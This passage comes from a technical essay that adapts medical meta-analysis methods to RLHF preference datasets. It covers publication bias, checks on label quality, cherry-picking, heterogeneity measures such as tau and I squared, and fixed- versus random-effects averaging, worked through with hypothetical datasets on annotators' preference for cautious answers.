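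A preference dataset whose effect is far from the others may likewise be flawed, or the difference may have an innocent explanation. Even in medicine, the innocent explanation is sometimes right. *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* links the drug's apparent benefit to how common parasitic worms were where each trial took place. A surprising effect therefore justifies examining a dataset closely, but is a poor reason to exclude it.

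### Results that stay unpublished

A reviewer can check only the studies that are available. In the United States, companies must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in seeking approval for a drug, and report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these records to compare 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals.

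The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as not positive. Someone reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The average standardized mean difference was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's complete data, and all 12 drugs looked better in the journals.

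Registration rules have since become stricter, and the problem has shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the analysis using 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found an inflation of 0.05, half the earlier figure.

There seems to be no comparable register for preference data, so the missing part is hard to measure. Companies that run chatbots collect comparisons from their own users but release few of them, so public collections probably over-represent paid annotators, AI labellers and visitors to comparison sites. Private conversations about health or money are probably rare in public data, for good reasons. Teams also have little incentive to release a pilot round in which annotators rejected the guidelines, or a dataset that produced a worse reward model. The direction of the bias could differ from one trait to the next, unlike with antidepressants, where it was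 predictable because companies wanted their drugs to look effective.

Selection also happens inside published datasets, and there its effect can be calculated. Suppose three annotators label each pair, each independently preferring the cautious answer 60% of the time, and the builders release only unanimous pairs. The cautious answer then wins in

$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3+0.4^3} = 77\%$$

of the released pairs. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times the original effect. In general, keeping only the pairs on which m such annotators agree multiplies the log-odds by m. Real pairs vary in how hard they are to judge, so the inflation won't be this neat, but a filtered dataset can seem to disagree with an unfiltered one when the annotators have the same preferences. Dong and colleagues' minimum score ratio for SHP pairs is a filter of this kind. The remedy is to get the unfiltered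 labels or, failing that, to apply the same filter to every dataset.

### What to check in a preference dataset

Medical reviewers usually rate each trial's risk of bias with a standard form that covers topics such as randomisation and missing outcomes. For the ivermectin prevention trials, Hill and colleagues also compared patients' characteristics between treatment groups, looked at the dates of randomisation, and checked that recruitment was balanced at each centre. Where they could get patient-level files, they searched them for duplicates and suspiciously uniform data.

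Reviewers disagree about whether meta-analyses should require individual patient data. Chemistry World describes a letter in *Nature Medicine* arguing that reviewers should request and examine the data on every patient. A reply in the same journal, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defends the use of summary data. This is less of a problem for preference data because dataset builders usually release the individual pairs, though information about the labellers is harder to get.

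The table below adapts the medical checks to preference datasets. The numerical limits are suggestions, and nobody appears to have tested whether excluding datasets by these rules improves a reward model.

| Check | What to compute | Exclude the dataset if | Flag it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label origin | Labeller, date and response models for 200 random pairs | Nobody can say who or what made the labels, or the dates are impossible | One AI model made all the labels |
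| Instructions and pay | Hourly pay, and median time per label against reading time | Pay depended on choosing a particular answer, or most labels came too fast for anyone to have read the responses | The instructions are missing, or the builders asked for something other than preference |
| Bots | Share of votes from accounts with implausible speed or one-sided choices | Over 5% of votes are suspect and the analyst can't remove them | The builders removed votes by an undisclosed rule |
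| Duplicates | Share of repeated pairs, and agreement between each two annotators | Long runs of identical labels recur under different annotator names | Over 1% of pairs are repeats (remove them) |
| Repeat-label agreement | Agreement on 200 pairs labelled twice, and errors on 50 pairs with an obvious answer | Agreement is no better than chance, or over 10% of the obvious pairs are wrong | Agreement is well below that of the other datasets |
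| Length bias | How often the longer response wins | It wins at least 95% of the time | It wins more than 65% of the time |
| Missing groups | Each group's share of labels against its share of intended users | The group that the reward model is for is absent | Correcting the shares would halve the effective sample |

The first check is where the labels came from, because the other checks mean little without it. In 2020 a company called Surgisphere supplied data on almost 100,000 COVID-19 patients for a paper in *The Lancet*, and the World Health Organization paused part of a large trial the next day. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* (O'Mathúna, 2022) describes the problems that then emerged. Surgisphere's papers included more Australian patients than Australia had diagnosed, the hospitals that journalists contacted had never heard of the company, and it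 refused independent checks on grounds of confidentiality. Its academic co-authors had never seen the data. A preference dataset whose builders can't show where its labels came from deserves the same suspicion, however large it is. Dates are easy to check, and a vote recorded before the model it rates existed is a sign of bad data, like a trial patient recorded as dying before the trial began.

Differences in instructions usually justify only flagging a dataset, because sensible builders ask annotators for different things. Labeling speed is stronger evidence of a problem. Two responses totaling 400 words take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a median of ten seconds per label means that most annotators did not read them. Pay helps explain this speed. At 20 cents a pair, a careful reader would earn $7.20 an hour, while someone who clicks every ten seconds would earn $72.

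The harm bots do depends on how they vote. If people prefer one kind of answer 70% of the time and a tenth of the votes are random clicks, the win rate falls to 68%. If the same tenth always vote against that answer, it falls to 63%. A small coordinated campaign can therefore distort the win rate more than a larger amount of careless voting. Single accounts are easier to judge. If the site places responses on the left or right at random, an honest voter has about a one in a million chance of picking the left one 20 times in a row. The analyst should also confirm that the placement was random, because if a stronger model's answers mostly appeared on the left, a habit of clicking left would look like a preference for that model.

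Copied labels leave a similar trace, an unusually long run of agreement between two annotators. At the 67% agreement rate in *WorldJen*, the chance that two independent annotators agree on 50 pairs in a row is about two in a billion. Long runs are more common when the answers are obvious, so this test works best on pairs that other annotators disagree about.

Repeat labels test whether there is any stable preference to learn. With 200 repeated pairs, agreement below about 57% can't be distinguished from chance. Low agreement can come from indifference as well as carelessness, so the check needs some pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct reply paired with a reply to a different question. If an annotator gets many of these wrong, taste can't be the explanation. Excluding annotators for disagreeing with the majority would be a mistake, because it would remove minority preferences along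 with careless work.

High win rates for longer responses should be interpreted with similar caution. If the longer response wins 70% of comparisons, that could reflect a real preference for longer answers. The analyst should control for length and treat it as a possible moderator. If the longer response wins 95%, few labels provide information about other qualities, and the dataset's builders may have assigned labels by a rule instead of judgement.

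Missing groups are the one fault on this list that reweighting can partly repair. Suppose a group makes up 30% of the intended users but supplied 30 of 1,000 labels. Each of its labels needs a weight of 10, and each of the others about 0.72. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{30 \times 10^2 + 970 \times 0.72^2} \approx 285$$

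The correction loses nearly three quarters of the information, and the result depends heavily on 30 labels. If the group supplied no labels, no weighting can make the dataset represent it. Even then, the dataset may be good evidence about everyone else, so excluding it makes sense only when the reward model is meant specifically for the missing group.

Some datasets will lack the information needed to decide whether to include them. Evidence4Health's *Ivermectin for COVID-19 review update* describes a useful way to handle such cases. The reviewers checked each trial's ethics approval and the plausibility of its results, and put doubtful trials on hold until their authors could vouch for them. They included 11 trials and found no evidence of benefit. Hill's experience suggests asking for records as well as assurances. For a preference dataset, a few hundred labels with timestamps and anonymous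 annotator IDs would often be enough.

A single fatal fault should probably exclude a dataset. If the flags were added up into a quality score instead, a dataset with invented labels could still score well on pay, length and coverage. It seems better to record lesser faults separately, so that the analyst can later test whether they explain differences in the effects.

### Setting the rules before seeing the results

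Inclusion rules can also distort the result. OrthoEvidence's *Meta-analyses Are Only As Good As The Studies They Combine* compares two ivermectin analyses from around the same time. One included 15 trials and found that the drug reduced deaths, while the other included 2 and found no clear effect. The stricter rules gave the more accurate result in this case, but an analyst can also use strict rules to get the answer they want.

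Yoneoka and Rieck (2023), in *A Note on Cherry-Picking in Meta-Analyses*, prove that an analyst with enough studies to choose from can usually find a subset that shows a significant effect when there is none. In their simulations this became easier as the true effects varied more, which is worrying for preference data. They also show how one plausible selection rule can reverse a conclusion about St John's wort, a herbal treatment for depression. All nine trials together gave an odds ratio of 1.47 in its favour (1.07 to 2.02), while only the trials with one definition of recovery gave 1.46 (0.75 to 2.82). The estimate barely changed, but a reader who looked only for statistical significance would have concluded that the herb didn't work.

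This matters even with few datasets. Suppose twelve independent datasets all have a true effect of zero and a standard error of 0.2. The four largest estimates will average about 0.20, and the usual formula will give that average a standard error of 0.10. An analyst who finds reasons to exclude the other eight therefore has a roughly even chance of a significant result.

Reward-model developers face a version of this when they try many mixtures and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Choosing data by performance is reasonable, and often the whole purpose, but the winning score is partly due to luck, so developers need a fresh test set to measure how good the chosen mixture is. A better score also doesn't show that the discarded datasets had bad labels, because those labels may reflect preferences that the benchmark doesn't reward.

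The standard protection in medicine is a public protocol that sets the rules in advance. Yoneoka and Rieck cite a survey in which only 16% of biomedical reviews had one. For preference data, the analyst can write down the checks and limits before estimating any effects, then ask a colleague who hasn't seen the estimates to apply them. Most of the checks in the table don't require knowing whether annotators preferred caution, jokes or anything else under study. Length is an exception if it is the effect being studied.

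If it is debatable whether to exclude a dataset, the analyst can report the average with and without it. Wijeysundera and colleagues planned their separate analysis of the DECREASE trials in advance, which made the contrast with the other trials much harder to dismiss as a convenient choice. Sometimes faults are discovered only after the results are known, as with Elgazzar's trial. The analyst should still remove the faulty dataset, but should then run the same check on every other dataset, including those with welcome results.

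## Measuring how much the datasets disagree

Datasets that pass these checks will still give different estimates. Some of the spread is due to chance, and some reflects real differences in annotators' preferences or instructions. Meta-analysts use Q to test whether chance alone could explain the spread, τ to measure the size of the true differences, and I² to express the share of the observed variation that comes from them. Readers often mistake I² for a measure of how large the differences are, and this mistake is particularly serious with preference data.

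### A worked example

This example uses five hypothetical datasets, A to E, that have passed the checks. The effect is the log-odds that annotators prefer the more cautious of two answers, and the standard errors already account for repeated annotators and prompts.

| Dataset | Effect | Standard error | Cautious answer wins | Weight | Distance from average | Contribution to Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
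| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 69% | 100 | 0.527 | 27.76 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 65% | 100 | 0.327 | 10.69 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 62% | 25 | 0.227 | 1.29 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52% | 400 | −0.173 | 11.98 |
| E | −0.60 | 0.20 | 35% | 25 | −0.873 | 19.06 |
| Total | | | | 650 | | 70.78 |

Each weight is one over the squared standard error, and the weighted average is 177.5/650 = 0.273. In 1954 the statistician William Cochran proposed squaring each estimate's distance from this average, multiplying by its weight and adding up the results:

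$$Q = \sum_k w_k\,(\hat\theta_k - \hat\theta)^2 = 70.8$$

If all K datasets had the same true effect, Q would average about K − 1, which is 4 here, and would exceed 9.5 only one time in twenty. A value of 70.8 or more would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times, so the five datasets almost certainly don't share one true effect.

Q does not show how large the differences are, because it grows with the number of datasets and with their size. DerSimonian and Laird's method converts it into an estimate of τ², the variance of the true effects. The numerator is the part of Q that chance doesn't explain, and the denominator turns it back into squared log-odds:

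$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{\sum w_k - \sum w_k^2 / \sum w_k}\right) = \frac{70.78-4}{650 - 181{,}250/650} = \frac{66.78}{371.15} = 0.180$$

The square root, τ, is 0.42, in the same units as the effects. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, those of two datasets picked at random differ by 1.13τ on average, or 0.48. Near even odds, that is a gap of 12 percentage points, such as win rates of 56% and 44%.

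I² compares the same excess with Q itself:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(K-1)}{Q}\right) = \frac{66.78}{70.78} = 94\%$$

About 94% of the variation between the five estimates comes from true differences, and the other 6% from sampling error.

Wrong standard errors affect these statistics unequally. Suppose the analyst had ignored repeated annotators, and the correct variances were 2.8 times as large, as in the earlier example with ten labels per person. Correcting the variances would lower Q to 25.3 and I² to 84%, but τ only to 0.40.

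Noisier labelling could explain why D's effect is so much smaller than A's, but not why E's is negative.

### Why I² misleads with large datasets

The I² formula is equivalent to

$$I^2 = \frac{\hat\tau^2}{\hat\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ² is a typical sampling variance, 0.0108 in the example. As datasets grow, σ² shrinks towards zero and I² approaches 100%, whatever the value of τ.

Suppose each of the five datasets had 100 times as many pairs and gave exactly the same estimates. The standard errors would be a tenth as large and the weights 100 times as large:

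$$Q = 7078, \qquad I^2 = \frac{7078-4}{7078} = 99.9\%, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac{7074}{37{,}115} = 0.191$$

τ moves from 0.42 to 0.44. The annotators disagree about caution as much as before, and the only change is that we have measured their disagreement more precisely.

This calculation is a little artificial. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I² in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, point out that larger studies would not give the same estimates, because each estimate would move closer to its own study's true effect. They therefore simulated new estimates based on 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. With the trials at their real size, I² was 18.6% and τ² was 0.018. With 64 times the precision, I² was 96.0% and τ² was 0.028. At the precision levels in between, the τ² estimates went down as well as up, which they attribute to chance. They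 also examined 157 published meta-analyses. Among those with some measured heterogeneity, I² rose with study size even at a given τ.

Many reviewers nonetheless treat I² as a measure of how far studies differ, and Rücker and colleagues cite reviewers who refused to combine trials because I² exceeded 50%. Such cut-offs come from the researchers who introduced I², who tentatively called 25% low, 50% moderate and 75% high. One of them, Julian Higgins, has since tried to discourage people from using them. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2026) explains that the labels were meant only for randomised trials. In meta-analyses of medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, the median I² is 22% when the effect is a log odds ratio. In 134 meta-analyses of prevalence, which estimate how common a condition is, the median was 96.9%,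 because surveys can be very large.

Preference datasets are more like those surveys than like trials. With 100,000 independent pairs in each dataset, the standard error of a log-odds near zero is about 0.006. A τ of 0.02, which amounts to half a percentage point in the win rate, would produce an I² of 91%. That difference is too small to matter for building a reward model, but an analyst who applied the medical cut-offs would probably conclude that almost no public preference datasets should be combined.

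I² is also a poor guide to which dataset to question. E is the only dataset in the example where the cautious answer loses, but removing it lowers I² only from 94.3% to 94.1%. Removing D, whose estimate is closest to the weighted average, lowers I² more, to 92.4%. Rücker and colleagues recall that Higgins raised this objection when other researchers proposed deleting outlying trials until I² fell below a chosen level.

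When I² is close to 100%, sampling error contributes almost nothing to the spread between estimates, so collecting more pairs from the same sources won't make the estimates agree. Money for new labels would be better spent on additional sources.

Rücker and colleagues recommend setting a limit for τ in advance to judge whether the differences matter. A reviewer who considers odds ratios of 0.8, 1 and 1.25 too far apart to combine in effect sets a limit of about 0.22. The example's τ is nearly twice that. For a reward model, a sensible limit depends on how strongly the scores will influence the language model. If the reward model reproduced these log-odds as scores, and training used the penalty strength of 0.1 from Dong and colleagues' experiments, a difference of one τ would change the relative probability of the cautious answer by a factor of about 70. Even a τ of 0.1 would change it by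 a factor of 2.7.

### How well five datasets determine τ

The estimate of 0.42 is very uncertain because it is a standard deviation calculated from only five values. Even if the datasets were so large that we knew all five true effects exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from 0.60 to 2.87 times their standard deviation. More pairs per dataset couldn't narrow the interval any further, but with 20 datasets it would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the standard deviation.

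The heterogeneity estimate also depends on the method used to calculate it. DerSimonian and Laird's formula is still the most widely used, according to the recent review *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, but it tends to underestimate heterogeneity that is moderate or high when the studies are small. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (2015) identified 16 estimators and considered two better, restricted maximum likelihood (REML) and one by Paule and Mandel. The medical review organisation Cochrane now makes REML the default in its software.

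REML looks for the τ² that makes the observed spread most probable, allowing for the fact that the analyst also had to estimate the average. It uses the weights w* = 1/(s² + τ²), where s is a dataset's standard error. Because these weights depend on the answer, the calculation repeats until τ² stops changing:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{\sum_k w_k^{*2}\left[(\hat\theta_k-\hat\theta^*)^2 - s_k^2\right]}{\sum_k w_k^{*2}} + \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^*}$$

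Here θ̂* is the average with the new weights. The estimate of τ² starts at 0.180, rises to 0.244 after the first step and converges to 0.268, so τ is 0.52 instead of 0.42. Paule and Mandel's method gives 0.53. The difference comes mainly from the weights. DerSimonian and Laird's formula uses the original weights, so D counts 16 times as much as E. Under REML the five weights are nearly equal, and E's large distance from the others raises the estimate.

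An analyst can also calculate an interval for τ by a method called the Q-profile. It recomputes Q with the weights 1/(s² + τ²) for every possible τ². If the value tried is the true one, Q should follow a known distribution, which for five datasets lies between 0.48 and 11.14 in 95% of cases. The interval contains every τ² that gives a Q in that range:

$$0.082 \le \tau^2 \le 2.51, \qquad 0.29 \le \tau \le 1.58$$

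At the lower end, two randomly chosen datasets would differ by about 8 percentage points in how often the cautious answer wins, and at the upper end by about 42. The datasets therefore disagree, but it's unclear from the data whether the disagreement is modest or extreme. Removing dataset E alone lowers Paule and Mandel's estimate from 0.53 to 0.29.

Better estimators can't remove this uncertainty about τ². *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance* compares several methods on real data, and all of them give wide intervals. It concludes that τ² can't be estimated very precisely "without using out-of-sample information".

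A Bayesian analysis supplies that information as a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of τ seemed before seeing the data. For example, a half-normal prior with scale 0.5 makes small values the most likely and gives a τ above 1 a probability of about 5%. Combining this prior with the five estimates gives a median of 0.52 for τ and a 95% interval from 0.27 to 1.00. The prior barely changes the lower end of the interval, but it removes the extreme values that five datasets can't rule out.

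The narrower interval is only as trustworthy as the prior. Medical statisticians can base their priors on past reviews. Higgins and López-López, for example, mention a reanalysis of 9,895 sets of trials from Cochrane reviews. Preference data has no such archive. One substitute would be to estimate τ for several other attributes in the same datasets, such as humour and formality, and use those values to form a prior for caution. This approach seems untested, and it assumes that people disagree about caution roughly as much as they do about the other attributes. Reporting the results under two or three priors would show how much they depend on the choice of prior.

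### Disagreement within a dataset

τ measures differences between datasets, but annotators within one dataset also disagree, and that disagreement can be high when τ is low or the reverse. Suppose the cautious answer wins 60% of the time in each of two datasets because every annotator is nearly undecided. Two of them judging the same pair would agree only 52% of the time, yet τ is zero. Now suppose the cautious answer wins 90% of the time in one dataset and 10% in another. Annotators in either dataset agree with their own colleagues 82% of the time, but the effects are +2.2 and −2.2.

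Merging equal amounts of the last two datasets would give a win rate of 50%. A reward model trained on the merged data would learn that people don't care about caution, even though nearly everyone in the data cares a lot. Without the dataset names, this disagreement looks the same as indifference.

Keeping the two sources of variation apart requires knowing who labelled what. If annotators in the same dataset have true effects that vary with standard deviation ω, a dataset with J annotators has an estimate with variance

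$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_k) = \tau^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{J_k} + \text{error from a limited number of labels}$$

When ω is 0.6, the choice of annotators adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.19 to a dataset with ten annotators and 0.6 to a dataset with one. Five datasets with one annotator each would therefore appear to have a τ of about 0.6, even if all the annotators were recruited in the same way and given the same instructions. UltraFeedback has this problem because GPT-4 is its only labeller.

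Disagreement within a dataset also depends on which pairs are being compared. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators agreed 72% of the time overall. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many of the original disagreements were probably oversights rather than differences in taste, though some researchers may also have deferred to their colleagues.

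Deleting all such disagreement as error would be a mistake. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons chosen by how much annotators agreed. The model trained only on low agreement was clearly the least accurate on held-out comparisons. The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the highest agreement.

The reward models also differed in which qualities they rewarded. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly than the full-range model's with ratings of factual consistency with the article (0.75 versus 0.35), but less strongly with ratings of relevance (0.51 versus 0.74). All four training sets came from the same collection, so the selection of pairs probably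 caused the difference.

### Measurements on real preference data

No published study appears to report τ for a set of preference datasets. We can estimate it roughly from the refusal effects calculated earlier for Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. Their standard deviation is 1.15, which includes some sampling error. Even ignoring that error, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.6 to 7.2 because there are only three values. Disagreement over refusals is probably not small, but we can conclude little else.

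*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (September 2024) measured another difference between datasets, which is how well they tolerate labelling errors. It tested HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and an early set of Arena votes, using reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the training labels reversed at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The result depended on the starting model as well as the data. With HH-RLHF, one 7-billion-parameter model kept 79%, while a version already trained as a chatbot, partly on HH-RLHF, kept 93%.

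However, accuracy can miss large differences between datasets. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers that to 62%. A reward model that correctly learns the 62% rate still ranks the same response first, so its accuracy may not fall, but the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.49. Two datasets can therefore give very different effect estimates even when the reward models trained on them get the same benchmark accuracy.

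The study also used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar the two responses in each pair are. HH-RLHF contains many more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on the less similar pairs often helped the smallest reward model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more. All of these measurements describe one dataset at a time, so they can't show whether the preferences in two datasets differ.

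*When Data is the Algorithm*, from November 2025, comes closer by judging five datasets against a common standard, a reward model called FsfairX. It checks how often FsfairX gives the higher score to the response labelled as preferred. The datasets were UltraFeedback, a version of HelpSteer, a collection of programming examples and two mixtures called TuluDPO and ORPO. In all but the programming data, FsfairX agreed with only 70% to 80% of the labels. Agreement was higher on the programming data, perhaps because its rejected answers contain deliberately inserted bugs. In HelpSteer, the two responses in most pairs had similar scores, so many of the labels FsfairX disagreed with may concern responses of almost equal quality.

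The authors call FsfairX independent, but this is only partly true, because Dong and colleagues trained it on a mixture that included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO also contains UltraFeedback data. The authors also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, from the Skywork team. The score differences had a similar distribution, with more extreme values in both directions. Similar distributions don't show that the two reward models contradicted the same labels, which would have been stronger evidence against those labels.

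Two datasets can also agree equally often with a common standard and still disagree with each other on many pairs. If two groups label the same pairs and each agrees with a reward model on 75% of them, the groups could agree with each other on anywhere from 50% to 100% of the pairs. They agree on 50% if they disagree with the reward model on entirely different pairs, and on 100% if they disagree with it on the same pairs.

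It would be wrong to conclude that 20% to 30% of the labels are mistakes. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, a share q of the labels is right, and the reward model is right in a share r of cases, with independent errors. The rate of agreement is

$$qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels, every label could be right and the model wrong a quarter of the time, or the model could always be right and a quarter of the labels wrong. If 90% of the labels are right, the model's accuracy r must be about 81%, and about a third of the labels it contradicts are wrong.

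Many pairs don't have a correct answer in this sense. If two annotators agree 72% of the time, as in the Reddit summaries, then even a reward model that always picked the response most annotators preferred would contradict at least 17% of individual labels. A group with its own consistent standard would also disagree with a reward model trained mostly on other people's choices.

The contradictions do contain useful information. *When Data is the Algorithm* tried keeping only the pairs on which FsfairX agreed with the label in HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. The average benchmark score of a Llama model trained on the data rose from 51.5 to 52.3, and that of a Qwen model from 58.5 to 58.8. Keeping pairs with large score gaps instead lowered both averages. In the paper's main mixture, leaving out the agreement filter lowered the Llama model's score by about 3 points, but that filter alone wasn't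 enough to beat TuluDPO. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, where answers can be right or wrong, so they are weak evidence about whether a preference for caution is a mistake.

Filtering of this kind also distorts any later measurement of preferences. Suppose a reward model favors the cautious answer in 80% of pairs, regardless of the label, and annotators in some dataset chose it in only 30%. Among the pairs where the two agree, the cautious answer wins

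$$\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8 + 0.7\times 0.2} = 63\%$$

of the time. A dataset whose annotators disliked caution now seems to favor it. Anyone who wants to filter with a reward model should therefore estimate the effects and τ from the original labels first.

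## Averaging under fixed-effect and random-effects models

An estimate of τ shows how far the datasets differ, but a developer who wants one reward model still needs a single number for each effect. Meta-analysts get that number from either a fixed-effect or a random-effects model, which make different assumptions about what the datasets have in common. For the five datasets on caution, the two models give nearly the same average, but one interval is five times as wide as the other. In a set of heart-attack trials from the 1990s, the two averages supported opposite decisions.

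### Two models and their weights

The fixed-effect model assumes that every dataset has the same true effect θ, so the estimates differ only because of sampling error. In the random-effects model, each dataset has its own true effect, and these effects follow a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ:

$$\text{fixed: } \hat\theta_k \sim N(\theta,\ s_k^2) \qquad\qquad \text{random: } \hat\theta_k \sim N(\mu,\ s_k^2+\tau^2)$$

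Both models weight each estimate by one over its variance, but the variances differ:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{s_k^2} \qquad\qquad w_k^* = \frac{1}{s_k^2+\tau^2}$$

The standard error of either average is one over the square root of its total weight. With DerSimonian and Laird's estimate of 0.180 for τ², the weights in the example are as follows.

| Dataset | Effect | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Share | Random-effects weight | Share |
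|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 100 | 15% | 5.27 | 21% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100 | 15% | 5.27 | 21% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 25 | 4% | 4.55 | 18% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 400 | 62% | 5.48 | 22% |
| E | −0.60 | 0.20 | 25 | 4% | 4.55 | 18% |
| Total | | | 650 | | 25.1 | |

Under the random-effects model, D's share of the total weight falls from 62% to 22%, while the share of E, the small outlier, rises from 4% to 18%. D has a large fixed-effect weight because its sampling variance is only 0.0025, compared with 0.04 for E. Adding the between-dataset variance of 0.180 raises these variances to 0.183 and 0.220, so D gets 1.2 times the weight of E instead of 16 times.

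The fixed-effect average is 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.35. The random-effects average is 0.30, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.69. The random-effects model gives D less weight, which raises the average, and E more weight, which lowers it. The averages are close partly because these two changes happen to nearly cancel.

If all five groups of annotators value caution equally, the fixed-effect average is the best estimate of that shared value. If they don't, it estimates a weighted average of their different values, in which D's annotators count for 62% because D has the most precise estimate. The random-effects average instead estimates μ, the mean effect across datasets of this kind, including ones nobody has collected yet.

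Some developers need neither the fixed-effect nor the random-effects average. If a reward model will serve exactly these five groups in equal numbers, its developer needs the simple average of their effects, which is 0.28. The interval for that average, 0.15 to 0.41, reflects only sampling error because no other groups matter. The average would still misrepresent the preferences of E's annotators.

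Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, argue that a single shared effect is seldom believable outside cases such as repeated measurements of a physical constant. The example shows what goes wrong when the assumption is false. If the true effects vary with a τ of 0.42, the real standard error of the fixed-effect average, as an estimate of μ, is

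$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sum w_k} + \tau^2\,\frac{\sum w_k^2}{\left(\sum w_k\right)^2}} = \sqrt{0.0015 + 0.180 \times 0.429} = 0.28$$

This is seven times the 0.039 that the fixed-effect formula gives. It is also larger than the random-effects standard error of 0.20, because relying so heavily on D wastes information from the other four datasets.

More pairs would make the fixed-effect interval even more misleading. With 100 times as many pairs and the same estimates, that interval would narrow to 0.27 to 0.28. The random-effects interval would hardly change, running from −0.10 to 0.66, because most of its uncertainty comes from having only five datasets.

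Even the random-effects interval is too narrow, since it treats τ as known, when five datasets determine it only roughly. In 2001 the statisticians Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp proposed a correction, which takes the standard error from the observed scatter of the estimates around their average:

$$s_{HK} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k w_k^*(\hat\theta_k-\hat\mu)^2}{(K-1)\sum_k w_k^*}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.87}{4 \times 25.1}} = 0.242$$

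The correction also replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with one from a t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For five datasets the multiplier is 2.78, and the interval becomes −0.37 to 0.97. With only two datasets the multiplier would be 12.7, and the interval would usually be too wide to be useful.

### Predicting the effect in a new dataset

All the intervals so far describe an average and don't show how far a new group might lie from it. Higgins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real meta-analysis of eight trials that showed no heterogeneity and an invented one of 80 studies with widely varying effects. They constructed the second to have the same random-effects average and interval as the first, so a reader who saw only the average would treat the two as the same finding.

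Their remedy is a prediction interval, which gives the range where the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall. It combines the spread of true effects with the uncertainty about the mean:

$$\hat\mu \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{SE}(\hat\mu)^2} = 0.297 \pm 3.18\,\sqrt{0.180+0.040}$$

With five datasets, the interval uses 3 degrees of freedom, which Higgins and colleagues describe as a compromise between several proposals. The table compares this interval with the others and shows each as a rate at which annotators prefer the cautious answer.

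| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Cautious answer wins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed-effect average | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 55% to 59% |
| Random-effects average | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 48% to 67% |
| Same, with Hartung-Knapp correction | 0.30 | −0.37 to 0.97 | 41% to 72% |
| Prediction for a new dataset | 0.30 | −1.19 to 1.79 | 23% to 86% |

The last row matters most for someone deploying a reward model on new users, because those users are another group with its own true effect, not the average of the five earlier groups of annotators. That effect could be anything from a clear dislike of caution to a strong preference for it. By the same approximation, there is a 29% chance that it is negative, in which case a reward model that gives caution a bonus of 0.3 would push the language model in the wrong direction for its users.

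The five existing datasets predict the new users' effect only to within 1.5 either way. About 400 independent pairs labelled by those users would estimate it to within 0.2, so collecting a small sample from them can be more informative about their preferences than a large collection of labels from other people.

Part of the prediction interval's width comes from having so few datasets. With fifty datasets and the same τ, the interval for the average would narrow to between 0.17 and 0.42, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.56 to 1.16. More data could not remove this remaining width, because it would reflect real disagreement between datasets. Restricted maximum likelihood gave a larger τ of 0.52, which widens the five-dataset prediction interval to between −1.52 and 2.11, or win rates from 18% to 89%.

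An average can be clearly positive while the prediction interval includes zero. Higgins and colleagues reanalysed 14 studies of how easily people with eating disorders switch between tasks. The average deficit was 0.36 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.53), but the prediction interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. A Bayesian analysis, which accounts more fully for uncertainty about τ, gave a wider interval, from −0.12 to 0.84.

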